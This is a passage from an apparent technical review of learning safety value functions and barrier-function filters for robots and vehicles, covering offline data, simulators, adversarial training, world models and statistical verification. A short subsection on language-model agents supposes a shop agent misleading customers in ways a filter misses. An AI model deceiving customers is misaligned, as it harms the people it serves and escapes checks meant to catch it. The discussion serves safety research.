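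PROCO also used a few real failures. For each task, Xue and colleagues kept 100 unsafe examples to check the language model's program. If the program missed any of them, they sent it back for correction. They also checked that it did not label too many safe recordings as unsafe. Without these checks, the final policies were considerably less safe.

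## What if the recorded data contain few or no failures?

Records of safe operation can prove that certain states are safe, but they do not show where the safe set ends. Most of the offline results described so far came from data that included failures. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also uses a dataset with both safe and unsafe trajectories. Airlines, for example, have no comparable collection of crashes. Methods that learn without failures usually treat unfamiliar states as unsafe. This reduces the risk of labelling a state safe when failure is already unavoidable, but it can restrict a system too much for it to do its task.

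### What safe records can show

Suppose 1,000 drivers approach the wall from the earlier example, and all of them brake at 2 m/s². At that rate a car doing 20 m/s needs 100 metres to stop, so every recorded state satisfies d ≥ v²/4. All these states are safe, because each recording shows the car stopping in time. The true boundary at 20 m/s is 40 metres. At that speed, a car between 40 and 100 metres from the wall can still stop and a car closer than 40 metres cannot, but the records contain neither kind of state. The records would be the same if the brakes could deliver no more than 2 m/s², so no method can find the boundary from them alone.

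The data lack coverage, meaning that they include too little of the space of states and actions. More recordings of gentle stops would not help. But a single recording of a driver who brakes at 5 m/s² from 100 metres away and stops 60 metres short of the wall would show that 40 metres is enough, if the brakes work equally well closer to the wall.

An engineer who knows the failure set can calculate g for any state, including those past a wall, without anyone crashing. But learning V also requires transitions that connect failures to the states before them, because updates on positive margins alone never produce a negative value.

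Knowledge of how the system moves can supply the missing connections. The shield of Galesloot and colleagues gets them from a list of possible transitions. The methods below instead use equations of motion, assume smoothness, or treat anything not in the data as suspect.

### Barrier conditions on expert demonstrations

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, assume that an engineer knows the equations of motion and has recordings of an expert staying safe. They surround the recorded states with a thin layer of artificial points and require the barrier function h to be negative there, so the learned safe region cannot extend past the data. The method needs no recorded actions for the artificial points, so nobody has to visit them.

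For each recorded state s and action a, h must also satisfy the control barrier condition introduced earlier:

rate of change of h under a ≥ −α(h(s)).

The expert's action thus serves as the one action that the condition requires in each state. To train a neural network, Robey and colleagues add up the amounts by which it falls short. Without the weights and a term that keeps the network's parameters small, the loss is the sum of

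- [m₁ − h(s)]₊ over recorded states well inside the data,
- [m₂ + h(s)]₊ over the artificial points, and
- [m₃ − α(h(s)) − rate of change of h under a]₊ over recorded state-action pairs.

Here [x]₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are small positive margins. If m₁ is 0.1, a recorded state with h = 0.04 adds 0.06 to the loss, and one with h = 0.3 adds nothing.

A loss of zero establishes the conditions only at the sampled points. The proof uses smoothness to extend them to the states in between. If the quantity in the third condition changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the condition holds with a margin of m₃ at a recorded state, then it holds at every state within m₃/L of that one. In a test with two state variables, m₃ was 0.01 and every state in the region was within 0.0167 of a recorded one, so L could be at most 0.6. Robey and colleagues checked numerically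 that the learned function met this limit and the theorem's other requirements.

The number of data points required grows exponentially with the number of variables. At roughly 60 points per variable, two variables need 3,600 points, and the six variables in the paper's aircraft example would need about 47 billion. The paper argues that fewer are needed in practice because experts visit only a small part of the state space. It also recommends demonstrations that show how to move away from danger, since an expert who only passes by it provides weak evidence that escape is possible.

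In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021), Lindemann, Robey and colleagues extended the approach to imperfect models of the motion and the sensors with known error bounds. They tested it on camera images in a driving simulator. The guarantee still depends on dense data and known smoothness constants.

### Treating unlikely actions as unsafe

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for known equations. Its method, iDBF, learns only from camera images and safe demonstrations. It first trains a network to estimate how likely the demonstrators were to take each action in each state. It then draws random actions, keeps the unlikely ones, and uses a learned model to predict the state one step after each. The predicted states serve as the unsafe examples in a loss like the one above.

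In a simulated room with an obstacle, a controller that headed straight for its goal spent 46.7% of the time in collision or outside the room. With the iDBF filter, this fell to 0.3%. For a simulated car in a corridor, the filter cut time in collision from 81% to 1.6%. A simpler filter that only blocked unlikely actions left 2.5% in the room and 8.8% in the corridor at its strictest setting, and it changed the controller's actions more, so looking ahead to where actions lead helped. Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that the iDBF filter does not guarantee safety, because training enforces the barrier conditions only at separate points.

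The demonstrations also took some care to produce, because they must contain no doomed states, even if the recording stops before the crash. Someone therefore has to recognise such states, and in the driving task a person collected the data by hand for this reason. In the room, the simulated robot moved at random, and the experimenters kept only the runs that passed a collision check. Collisions are harmless in simulation, but a real robot would have to collide to produce the discarded runs.

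A more basic problem is that rare actions are not always dangerous. None of the 1,000 gentle drivers braked fully, so iDBF would treat full braking as suspect. A car that starts at 100 metres and 20 m/s and brakes fully for one second reaches 82.5 metres and 15 m/s, where gentle braking would stop it with 26 metres to spare. iDBF would label that state unsafe, although slower drivers may have passed through it safely.

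### Inferring danger from what experts avoid

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, look for states that experts had a reason to visit but avoided. The method suits hazards that are hard to define, such as following another car too closely. It needs a model of the system and a reference controller that pursues the task without regard to safety. If the reference controller would drive through an area that the experts always go around, the method treats that area as dangerous.

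The learner repeatedly trains a classifier to distinguish the experts' states from those its own filtered controller visits, then uses the classifier to improve the filter. Once the classifier converges, it labels simulated runs, and the learner trains a barrier function on these labels. Yang and Sibai cite an earlier proof that an ideal version of this procedure identifies both the failures and the doomed states. In four simulated tasks, their method outperformed iDBF and the method of Lindemann and colleagues, and did about as well as a barrier function trained with correct labels.

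The inference fails if experts avoid states for reasons other than safety. If the reference controller holds 20 m/s until 40 metres from the wall and the experts brake from 100 metres for comfort, the learner will label the 60 metres in between as unsafe. Yang and Sibai note that the learned unsafe region is then larger than the true one, which is the less harmful error.

### Penalising optimism about unfamiliar states

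If the data contain some failures but too few to cover the boundary, the learner can use those failures and be conservative about states the data don't cover. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) start from trajectories with states labelled safe or unsafe. Their Conservative Control Barrier Functions add a penalty borrowed from conservative Q-learning. At each safe state, the learner samples random actions, predicts the next states with a learned model, and adds to the loss a smoothed maximum of the barrier function h over those states. This pushes h down at unfamiliar states, while the loss terms for recorded safe states keep it high there.

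Unlike iDBF, the method never labels a state unsafe just because the action leading to it was rare. If another recorded run passed through that state safely, that evidence can outweigh the penalty.

Tabbara and Sibai tested the filters on a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, using five different task controllers. Without a filter, the average cost was 1.49 times the permitted amount. The conservative filter reduced this ratio to 0.59, while the average reward fell only from 0.32 to 0.30. The same barrier function without the penalty raised the ratio to 2.34, and iDBF raised it to 5.1. A poor filter can be worse than no filter because it steers the system into states where its estimates are wrong. Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee for their filter either.

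### Carrying margins back from the failures

In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) combine a barrier function with the safety Bellman equation to calculate how far ahead a failure lies, which none of the training losses above does. They assume that the designer knows g, and train h with the discounted update of Fisac and colleagues. Like FISOR, the offline method described earlier, V-OCBF replaces the maximum over actions with expectile regression, so h never depends on the value of an untried action.

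The filter needs a model of the motion to calculate how fast h changes under each action, and V-OCBF learns one from the same records. It uses this model only to run the filter, not to train h, because the model can be wrong about actions outside the data. In the car test below, training h through the learned model raised the share of unsafe episodes from 1.7% to 5.4%. Giving the filter the true equations of motion at run time lowered the share to 0.5%.

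The test used a simulated car that moved at constant speed near a round obstacle. Each barrier function supervised the same controller, which imitated the recorded behaviour, while FISOR used its own policy. The last column gives the share of starting states from which the car stayed safe, estimated from over 100,000 runs.

| Method | Unsafe episodes | Reward | Safe starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
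| Imitation without a filter | 51.1% | 20.5 | 42.5% |
| Barrier conditions on demonstrations (Robey and colleagues) | 7.5% | 44.6 | 81.9% |
| iDBF | 7.1% | 48.2 | 83.3% |
| Conservative barrier function | 6.4% | 49.7 | 90.9% |
| FISOR | 4.2% | 52.3 | 90.1% |
| V-OCBF | 1.7% | 54.9 | 92.6% |

In a second task, a boat had to avoid two obstacles in a current up to twice as fast as the boat. With V-OCBF, 2.4% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 11.6% for the method of Robey and colleagues and 14.2% for FISOR.

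Much of the improvement seems to come from carrying safety margins back from later states to earlier ones. When Tayal and colleagues averaged the recorded outcomes in the car task instead of favouring the best ones, 3.5% of episodes were unsafe, still about half the rate of the other barrier methods.

However, V-OCBF's training data included failures. The car's data came from 1,500 runs with random steering and random starting states, and about 3% of those states would lie inside the obstacle. Random steering also puts iDBF at a disadvantage, because no action is much less likely than another. With failure-free records, every V-OCBF target would be positive, and the method has no penalty to lower its values for unfamiliar states. The results are good evidence for V-OCBF when the data include failures, but they do not show that it can replace iDBF when the data include none.

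### Learning only from a safe policy

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) sets the stricter requirement that training should never visit an unsafe state. All the data come from a behaviour policy that stays inside a safe set. The policy need not be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the learner to find improvements. It can collect new data during training or supply a fixed set of recordings.

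The learner estimates ordinary reward values, Q, rather than safety values. For a transition with reward r, its target is

r + γλ ln( sum over a′ of π(a′|s′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/λ) ).

Here π(a′|s′) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a′ in state s′, adjusted slightly so that it is never zero. The expression acts like a maximum that gives rare actions less weight, and λ sets how strongly the learner must follow the behaviour policy. The final policy chooses each action with probability proportional to π(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ). If the behaviour policy takes one action 99.9% of the time and another 0.1%, the rarer action needs a value 6.9λ higher to become equally likely.

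The method thus produces a policy that stays near a safe one, but it doesn't learn a safety value function. A large enough estimated reward can still make the policy choose an untested action. Lim and colleagues also accept a small probability of unsafe states in practice.

In both experiments, the safe policy relied on existing knowledge of how to stay safe. For a 16-square grid with holes in the ice, a handwritten policy gave zero probability to any action leading into a hole, which amounted to knowing the sign of every action's safety value. For a cart balancing a pole, the policy was a network trained to imitate a standard feedback controller with some random variation.

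The learner can randomly vary the original policy's actions only as far as that policy's safety margin allows. A driver who brakes fully at 40 metres may be safe but have no room to vary, because any weaker braking would cause a crash. One who starts braking gently at 100 metres can vary a great deal.

The method learned to balance the pole well with the feedback controller as the behaviour policy. When it had to reconstruct a continuous behaviour policy from safe recordings, the result was too cautious and performed poorly. Lim and colleagues attribute this to errors in the reconstructed policy and note that some competing methods benefited from extrapolating beyond the data.

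### How much room caution costs

A filter that rejects unfamiliar states does not wrongly label them safe, but the region it accepts may be too small to work in. The two-variable test of Robey and colleagues is an extreme example. Failure meant that either variable exceeded 1. If the controller did nothing, both variables shrank towards zero, so every state outside the failure set was safe. The experts had moved in circles, and the learned safe region was a ring with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of about 0.4. The ring covers only a tenth of the area of the disc of radius 1, all of which was safe.

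The certified ring excluded its centre, which was safe, because the method had placed artificial unsafe points there. Robey and colleagues propose omitting such points wherever every path to danger crosses the certified region. In their simulations, the system returned to the ring from well outside it, so the filter was useful beyond the region the proof covered.

The car test of Tayal and colleagues suggests a smaller loss. The car's tightest turn had a radius of 0.6 units and the obstacle a radius of 0.2. If the obstacle was the only hazard, the true safe set was about 95% of all states. V-OCBF fell short of this by about 2 percentage points, the conservative barrier function by 4, and the other two barrier methods by 12 to 13. These shortfalls were measured in test runs rather than from the regions the functions certified, so they include crashes as well as excessive caution.

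A region can also contain most of the safe set and still make a filter needlessly restrictive in some states. Among states up to 200 metres from the wall and up to 20 m/s, the region that the 1,000 gentle drivers covered, d ≥ v²/4, contains 89% of the safe set. But with 40 metres of clear road, a filter based on that region would limit the car to 12.6 m/s, when 20 m/s would be safe.

Effects on the task are therefore more informative, and they vary widely. When Tabbara and Sibai gave a simulated robot camera images and a controller that imitated all the recorded runs, their conservative filter reduced collisions from 36% of episodes to none, but the robot reached its goal in 86% of episodes instead of 98%. In a simpler version without images, iDBF let the robot reach its goal in only 6% of episodes on average, and with one controller the robot also collided in every episode. Tabbara and Sibai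 attribute these results to overlapping labels, since states that iDBF marked as unsafe lay among the recorded safe ones.

An engineer can make the recorded boundary less conservative by choosing better demonstrations. If the drivers brake at 4 m/s² instead of 2, the boundary at 20 m/s moves from 100 metres to 50 without any crashes. But the most useful safe recordings are also the riskiest to make, because a driver who waits until 50 metres to brake has only 10 metres of margin for error.

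## Can a simulator or learned model take the failures instead?

A learner can crash in a simulator any number of times without endangering anyone. Safety policies trained this way have kept real four-legged robots on their feet while people pulled at them. But the results depend on the simulator's accuracy, which is hardest to check in the states where failures happen. Models learned from recordings have the same weakness, because the recordings often contain little data about those states.

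### Solving known equations on a grid

If an engineer trusts the equations of motion, nobody has to explore. A computer lays a grid over the possible states, stores one number for each grid point, and runs the value iteration described earlier on every point. For the braking car, 100 distances and 100 speeds give 10,000 points. The grid includes states in which a crash is unavoidable, but no car has to visit them.

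A grid with 100 points per variable needs a million points for three variables and 10¹² for six. At four bytes per point, one copy of the six-variable function takes 4 terabytes, which explains the practical limit of six variables mentioned earlier. The grid for a simulated race car with five variables, discussed below, has 91 million values, or about 39 points per variable. At the same resolution, a four-legged robot with 36 variables would need about 10⁵⁷ values.

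Coarser grids lose accuracy. Bansal and Tomlin (2020) report in *DeepReach* that numerical errors quickly accumulated in attempts to handle seven variables with a very coarse grid. Other shortcuts split a large system into smaller ones or assume its equations have a convenient form, but Ganai and colleagues observe that these do not necessarily scale to the systems that learned controllers handle.

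Splitting a system can also hide dangers. Suppose two aircraft are trying to avoid a third that is chasing them. An engineer who computes the unsafe states for each pair and combines them might miss states where each pair looks safe on its own but a collision among the three is unavoidable, because an aircraft's only escape from the pursuer leads into the other aircraft.

### Training a network to satisfy the equation

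DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network. The network takes a state s and a time t and outputs V(s, t), the best worst-moment margin that the controller can secure between t and a fixed deadline T. In continuous time, the safety Bellman equation becomes

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(s, t), g(s) − V(s, t) } = 0, with V(s, T) = g(s).

H is the rate at which V changes as the state moves, if the controller picks the action that raises V fastest and the disturbance then reduces that rate as much as possible. If the worst moment is now, V equals g and the second term is zero. If the worst moment is still to come, V stays constant along the best trajectory and the first term is zero.

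At each training step, the computer draws random states, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation, and adjusts the network to reduce this error. Training needs no examples of correct values. It also penalizes any difference between V and g at the deadline, to rule out the false constant solutions described earlier. The network first learns the values at the deadline, then at progressively earlier times.

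The equation contains slopes of V, so the network has to represent slopes accurately. Many common networks are built from straight-line pieces and do this badly because the slope is constant within each piece. Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions instead. The average squared error was about ten times as large with three other common choices.

They tested the method on two vehicles that moved at the same constant speed, with one trying to hit the other within a second. This problem has three variables in relative coordinates and a nearly exact known solution. After about 7 billion sampled states and 16 hours on one graphics processor, the network misclassified 0.43% of the volume. They then solved three larger problems:

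| Problem | State variables | Training time | Comparison with a known solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, separate coordinates | 6 | 17 hours | error similar to the 3-variable version |
| Two vehicles avoiding a pursuer and each other | 9 | 20 hours | none |
| Two cars passing a stranded car | 10 | 25 hours | none |

The six-variable result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the six-variable problem is the three-variable one written with redundant coordinates. The nine-variable network, however, found states that were dangerous only because of how all three vehicles interacted. In a simulated example that started in one of these states, the pursuer forced the other two vehicles to collide. When it started just outside these states, the two narrowly escaped.

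Bansal and Tomlin do not expect the method to overcome the exponential growth in computation in general. They suggest that it worked on these problems because the value functions had a simpler underlying structure. They also acknowledge that prediction errors make safety hard to guarantee. El-Hajj and colleagues add that this kind of training enforces the equation locally, which does not by itself show that the network has learned the right function overall. The average error could be small even if the network is wrong about a narrow region of doomed states that the random samples rarely hit.

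### Training against an adversary

A simulator never matches the real system exactly. Engineers often vary friction, mass or wind at random during training so that the policy learns to cope with differences. But random variation rarely produces the worst case. If a disturbance has five independent components that must all fall in the most harmful tenth of their ranges, a random draw does this once in 100,000 tries on average, and the most harmful sequence over many steps is far rarer.

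Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, train an adversary to find such cases. The simulator's equations become f(s, a, d), where d is a disturbance within bounds that the designer sets, and the value function satisfies

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ max over a, min over d of min{ g(s), V(f(s, a, d)) }.

The disturbance comes second, so it can respond to the controller's action. Three networks learn together. One estimates the safety value, one controls the car, and one, the adversary, chooses disturbances to make the car crash. The adversary updates more often than the controller, which gives it time to find weaknesses in each new version. Training also keeps a set of the strongest past adversaries so that the controller does not learn to beat only the latest one.

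The test used the simulated race car because its five variables are few enough for a grid to compute the correct answer. The car drove along a road 1.2 metres wide with five obstacles. Its control network had under 70,000 parameters, compared with the grid's 91 million values. The safety critic wrongly rated states as safe at a rate of 1.4% and as unsafe at a rate of 20.4%. The learned controller was less reliable than its critic. Against the worst disturbance computed from the grid, it crashed from 10.4% of the states from which the best controller would have survived.

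They then compared three filters from 395 starting states, with the same worst-case disturbance attacking the car:

- A filter that used the sign of the critic's estimate kept the car safe in 94% of runs.
- A filter that simulated the proposed action, followed by the safety policy against the learned adversary, kept it safe in 99%.
- A filter that calculated everywhere the disturbances could push the car, and required all those positions to be clear of obstacles for five seconds, kept it safe in 100%.

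The 99% filter sometimes failed because the learned adversary was not the worst possible one. In 12% of the states from which the controller could be beaten, the learned adversary failed to beat it, so the simulation wrongly predicted safety. The third filter does not rely on the adversary, but it intervened more often. Raising the critic's threshold slightly above zero also gave 100%, although Hsu and colleagues note that the right threshold is hard to choose before using the system. The learned controller could survive from all 395 starting states, so the 100% score does not cover the 10.4% of states from which it could not.

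### What happened on real robots

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to two four-legged robots with 36 state variables and 12 control inputs. A robot failed if any part other than a foot touched the ground. During training, the simulated adversary could push the robot's body with a force of up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms.

While the robot walks, the filter runs a physics simulation in which the robot tries the task policy's proposed action, then follows the safety policy while the adversary attacks. The filter accepts the action if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling. One simulation is enough in principle, because a strategy that beats the strongest opponent also beats every other. The race car tests show why this reasoning is weaker when the opponent is a trained network.

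The experimenters put the filters on the real robots without any further training. People pulled the robots with a rope, and one robot also crossed irregular ground, which had not been part of the simulation. The table gives the number of runs without a fall:

| Test | Simulated contest | Critic's estimate | No filter | Manufacturer's controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit S40, pulling | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not tested |
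| Spirit S40, irregular ground | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | not tested |
| Unitree Go2, pulling | 8 of 10 | not tested | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

These are good results for a policy trained only in simulation, especially because many of the pulls exceeded the 50-newton limit. When the Spirit was pulled with forces up to about 10% above the limit, the policy from the simulated contest kept it upright in 33 of 35 pulls. The Go2 fell only at forces above 100 newtons. But the difference between 8 and 7 successes in the last row is too small to show an advantage over the manufacturer's controller, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that people cannot pull exactly the same way twice.

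The filter also made the Spirit take 2.5 times as long to reach its goal on irregular ground as it did in the successful runs without a filter. That delay is reasonable if it keeps a rescue robot from falling, but a delivery company might accept a few falls to save time.

The choice of training goal mattered as much as the adversary. Policies trained only to avoid failure overreacted on the real robot and flipped it over almost immediately. Those trained to reach a stable stance without failing did much better. The one trained against an adversary withstood pulls of 100 to 150 newtons, depending on the direction, compared with 43 to 72 for one trained with random disturbances. A fixed pose withstood 140 to 174 newtons, so bracing was a good defence, but the robot can't move around while holding a fixed pose.

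Training three networks against each other can be unstable, because each improvement in one changes what the others need to learn. In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) adjust the critic to anticipate how the controller and adversary will respond. They prove that training then settles at a local equilibrium if the networks start close enough to it, but this does not establish that the critic has found the true V. Each training step requires about 1.8 times the usual computation in the version they recommend for large problems. On a real four-legged robot, the resulting policy withstood varied pulls from a person, while a policy trained by the earlier method fell under smaller ones. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same training method for a contest between robots with 62 observed quantities and 12 control inputs.

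A robot may also need to stay safe after reaching its goal. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap, both in simulation and in reality. A filter that only required the robot to reach the far side often got it across, but in a position that made it fall while landing. A filter that also required it to remain safe afterwards succeeded significantly more often. Its training included simulated pushes of up to 30 newtons, partly to allow for errors in the simulator.

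### What the adversary leaves out

The adversary can only do what the designer allows. Suppose the simulator lets it reduce the braking car's deceleration from 5 to 4.5 m/s², which moves the learned boundary at 20 m/s from 40 to 44.4 metres. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², a car that starts braking at that boundary hits the wall at 6.7 m/s. An engineer who allows for braking as weak as 3 m/s² avoids this crash, but the car then has to start braking 67 metres away on every road.

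The designer therefore has to find bounds that include the real differences without making the filter too restrictive. Measurements from safe operation help, but they may miss differences that appear only near failure. A simulator may predict a robot's walk accurately and still be wrong about how its foot slips during a fall. The humanoid tests described earlier showed how much accuracy a learned function can lose when it is moved to a real robot.

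Simulation is still useful despite these errors, because a policy that has learned to recover in a simulator should fail less often in its first real trials than one that starts with no experience. But this does not justify assuming that the first real trial will be safe.

### Learning inside a world model

For some tasks, nobody can write a good simulator. Simulating a spilling bag of sweets, for example, would require equations for the bag's folds and the movement of every sweet. A world model learns to predict such events from recordings of video and the robot's actions. It compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that list.

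A latent safety filter learns its safety value inside these predictions:

1. Train the world model on recordings.
2. Train a classifier to recognise failures from the latent state. Its output serves as the safety margin g.
3. Start from recorded situations and let a policy try different actions in the world model.
4. Apply the discounted safety update to the predicted transitions, as though they had really happened.
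5. Use the resulting critic and safety policy to filter a task policy on the robot.

As in PROCO, the learner can try actions that nobody took in a particular situation, and it can discover that failure is unavoidable from a situation even if the recording stopped before the failure happened.

Researchers have tested latent safety filters on three tasks with camera images. The first was a simple navigation problem, where they could compare the filter with one that knew the robot's true state. In the second, a simulated robot arm could touch, push and tilt the objects around it, as long as none toppled. In the third, a real arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The last two are difficult to describe with a hand-written margin, because contact is allowed and the danger depends on how the objects respond.

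The learner still relies on past failures. A classifier needs examples of spills to recognize them, and a world model trained without any has little basis for predicting how a spill begins. Such data is easier to collect by spilling sweets than by letting a surgical robot fail, so this approach is most useful where people can safely stage failures or already have recordings of them.

### One filter for several robots

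*CrossSafe* uses a learned representation to train a single safety critic and safety policy shared by several two-armed robots. A large pretrained network turns camera images and each robot's structure into a latent state, and the method then adds how fast each part of the arm is moving. Unlike the latent safety filters above, it learns from crashes in a conventional simulator rather than from a world model's predictions.

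The tests used five robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting bread in a basket. The experimenters placed a drinks carton in the robot's path, and the controller planning the robot's movements had no information about it. Training started with 500 recorded runs, some of which ended in collisions, and continued for two days with new simulated runs. The experimenters trained each filter on four robots and tested whether it could protect the fifth.

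| | Collision rate | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.1% | 32.2% |
| Filter on robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% |
| Filter on the robot left out | 49.8% | 29.4% |

The filter reduced collisions even on a robot with seven joints per arm after training only on robots with six, so it transferred some knowledge. Filters trained on a single robot had a collision rate of 54.4% on unfamiliar robots. But the benefit varied, and on one unfamiliar robot the filter raised the collision rate from 51.6% to 56.0%.

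A filter that still allows collisions in 40% of runs is far from ready for critical use. One possible cause is its discount factor of 0.9. With the margins of 1 and −1 from the earlier example and 25 decisions a second, that discount would make a state look safe even when an unavoidable collision was only 0.28 seconds away. The full calculation was also too slow for a moving robot on the hardware used, since it took 73 milliseconds and 25 decisions a second leave only 40 milliseconds for each. A simulation can be paused while the calculation finishes. *CrossSafe* lists tests on real robots as future work.

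### When imagined failures and escapes are false

World models are least reliable for out-of-distribution actions, and searching for a safe policy can make this worse. Suppose a model is trained on drivers who never brake harder than 2 m/s², so it has to extrapolate to full braking. If it estimates 6.25 m/s², it predicts that a car doing 20 m/s can stop in 32 metres. At 36 metres from a wall, the learner would choose full braking to avoid a crash and assign a value of +4. The real brakes deliver 5 m/s², so the true value is −4 and the car hits the wall at 6.3 m/s.

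As in offline learning, the search for the best predicted outcome tends to find such errors. An error in the other direction produces a false failure. If the model underestimates the brakes' maximum deceleration as 3 m/s², it classifies a car 50 metres from the wall as unable to stop in time, although the real car could stop with 10 metres to spare. A filter based on this model would never let the car get close enough to correct the mistake.

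Averaging over more imagined runs does not help, because every run repeats the same error. The learner needs some way to recognise when the model is guessing. As in ActSafe, the disagreement between several trained models can serve as a warning. Let u(s, a) be this disagreement and ε the most that the designer will accept. The designer can then replace the margin with

min{ g(s), ε − u(s, a) },

which is negative if the state is a failure or the prediction is too uncertain. The learned value is positive only if the system can avoid both failures and unfamiliar situations. An imagined escape that depends on an untested action no longer counts.

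The drawback is the same excessive caution as in methods that learn only from safe recordings. If the models' predictions differ for every braking rate above 2 m/s², the car has to brake as early as the 1,000 gentle drivers did.

A harder problem arises if the car is already 80 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s² will certainly cause a crash. Braking at 2.5 m/s² would just avoid one, but the filter also classes it as a failure because it is unfamiliar. If both kinds of failure have similar margins, the filter has little basis for choosing the action that might work over the one that cannot. A designer can reduce this problem by giving actions that are certain to fail a much lower margin than actions whose outcomes are uncertain. The filter then takes unfamiliar actions only when no familiar action is safe.

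Disagreement among models is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Models trained on the same dry roads may all predict the same wrong stopping distance on ice, and testing them on held-out recordings from those roads would not reveal the mistake. A low threshold ε gives some protection against small errors, but no threshold can detect an error that all the models share.

### Language-model agents

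The same approach could apply to language-model agents, such as one that runs an online shop. The agent could practise with simulated customers and suppliers, and its safety margin could be the money left in its account. Suppose it has €5,000, owes €8,000 in ten days and can earn at most €2,000 before then. Its balance is still positive, but it can no longer avoid bankruptcy, because it will be at least €1,000 short when the debt is due. A safety value learned from simulated trading could warn against the order that created the debt, whereas a filter that checks only the wording of each message would not flag it.

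Financial losses are easy to label as failures, but many other harms are not, as Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge in their proposal for filtering chatbots. To learn which conversations lead to a customer being misled, the agent needs a person or another model to judge when that has happened. If a subtle deception isn't labelled as a failure, the conversation will be scored as safe however many times the agent practises it. The simulated customers are also models, and an agent may learn to avoid harming them in ways that do not work with people.

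## How can a learned safety value function be checked?

An engineer can check a learned safety value function by running the system from random states that the function accepts and counting failures. The engineer can also raise the function's threshold until few accepted states lead to failure, or prove that every accepted state is safe. Recent proofs cover systems with up to six state variables. Each approach needs either trials on the real system or a model of it. Trials can bring back the danger that training avoided, and results from a model depend on the model's accuracy.

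### Why a low training loss proves nothing

A low training loss does not rule out dangerous errors, because the loss averages a network's deviation from the safety Bellman equation over sampled states. Suppose a network is exact except in a patch containing one state in a million, where the true value is −1 and the network outputs +1. Its average squared error is only 0.000004, but a filter would still let the system into that patch, and a task policy that earns more reward there would learn to enter it. *ConDR* (2026) notes that a network recovers the exact value function only as its error goes to zero over the whole domain.

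If training used a discount, even a loss of zero would not be enough to verify the value function, because the exact solution of the discounted equation can mark states as safe even when a violation is unavoidable. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) examined a network trained by a method that earlier researchers had used, without verification, to protect a real robot dog. The network rated a starting state as safe, but the run from that state ended in a violation.

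A filter does not need the exact V, however. Let π be a fixed backup policy and f_π(s) the next state under it. The states with a learned value V(s) ≥ 0 form a safe region if each of them meets two conditions:

- g(s) ≥ 0, so the state is not itself a failure.
- V(f_π(s)) ≥ 0, so the backup policy keeps the system in the region.

A system that starts in the region can then stay there forever. The cautious function d − v²/8 passes this check for the braking car, although most of its values are wrong. The reckless function d − v²/16 fails because its value is +5 at 30 metres and 20 m/s, but drops to −1.6 after one second of full braking, when the car is at 12.5 metres and 15 m/s. An engineer with a model can find this error from a single step, without simulating the crash.

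A single exception invalidates the argument, because the system can leave the region at that point. A check must therefore show that exceptions are rare or that there are none.

### Counting failures in random trials

The simplest check is to start the system in randomly chosen accepted states, let the fallback policy control it, and count failures. If each trial fails with probability p, all n independent trials succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

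Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. For a claim of at most one in a billion, it takes 3 billion, or about 5,700 years at one minute per trial.

The system also has to be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it gets through 30,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, it passes 74% of the time. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim then takes about 47,000 trials.

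An engineer who retrains the network after a failure has to restart the count of trials, because the earlier trials tested a different network. Consecutive decisions in one run also don't count as separate trials. At 50 decisions a second, 30,000 decisions cover ten minutes of driving, perhaps all on the same dry road.

### Raising the threshold

A function that fails such a test may still be useful. Errors near the boundary do the most damage, so the engineer can accept only states with V(s) ≥ δ for some positive δ. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, show how to attach a probability to a given δ:

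1. Draw N states independently from those with a learned value of at least δ.
2. Simulate the learned policy from each state and record the worst-moment margin.
3. Count the runs that fail, k.
4. Choose a small β, such as 0.05, and find the smallest ε for which

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure rate were ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the accepted states are unsafe. If ε is too large, the engineer raises δ and repeats the procedure.

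With k = 0 and β = 0.05, the formula reduces to the 3/n rule. Lin and Bansal use β = 10⁻¹⁶, which changes the 3 to about 37, so near-certainty requires only about twelve times as many clean trials as 95% confidence. An engineer who tries 100 thresholds has 100 chances of getting a lucky sample. Dividing β by 100 corrects for this and adds few trials.

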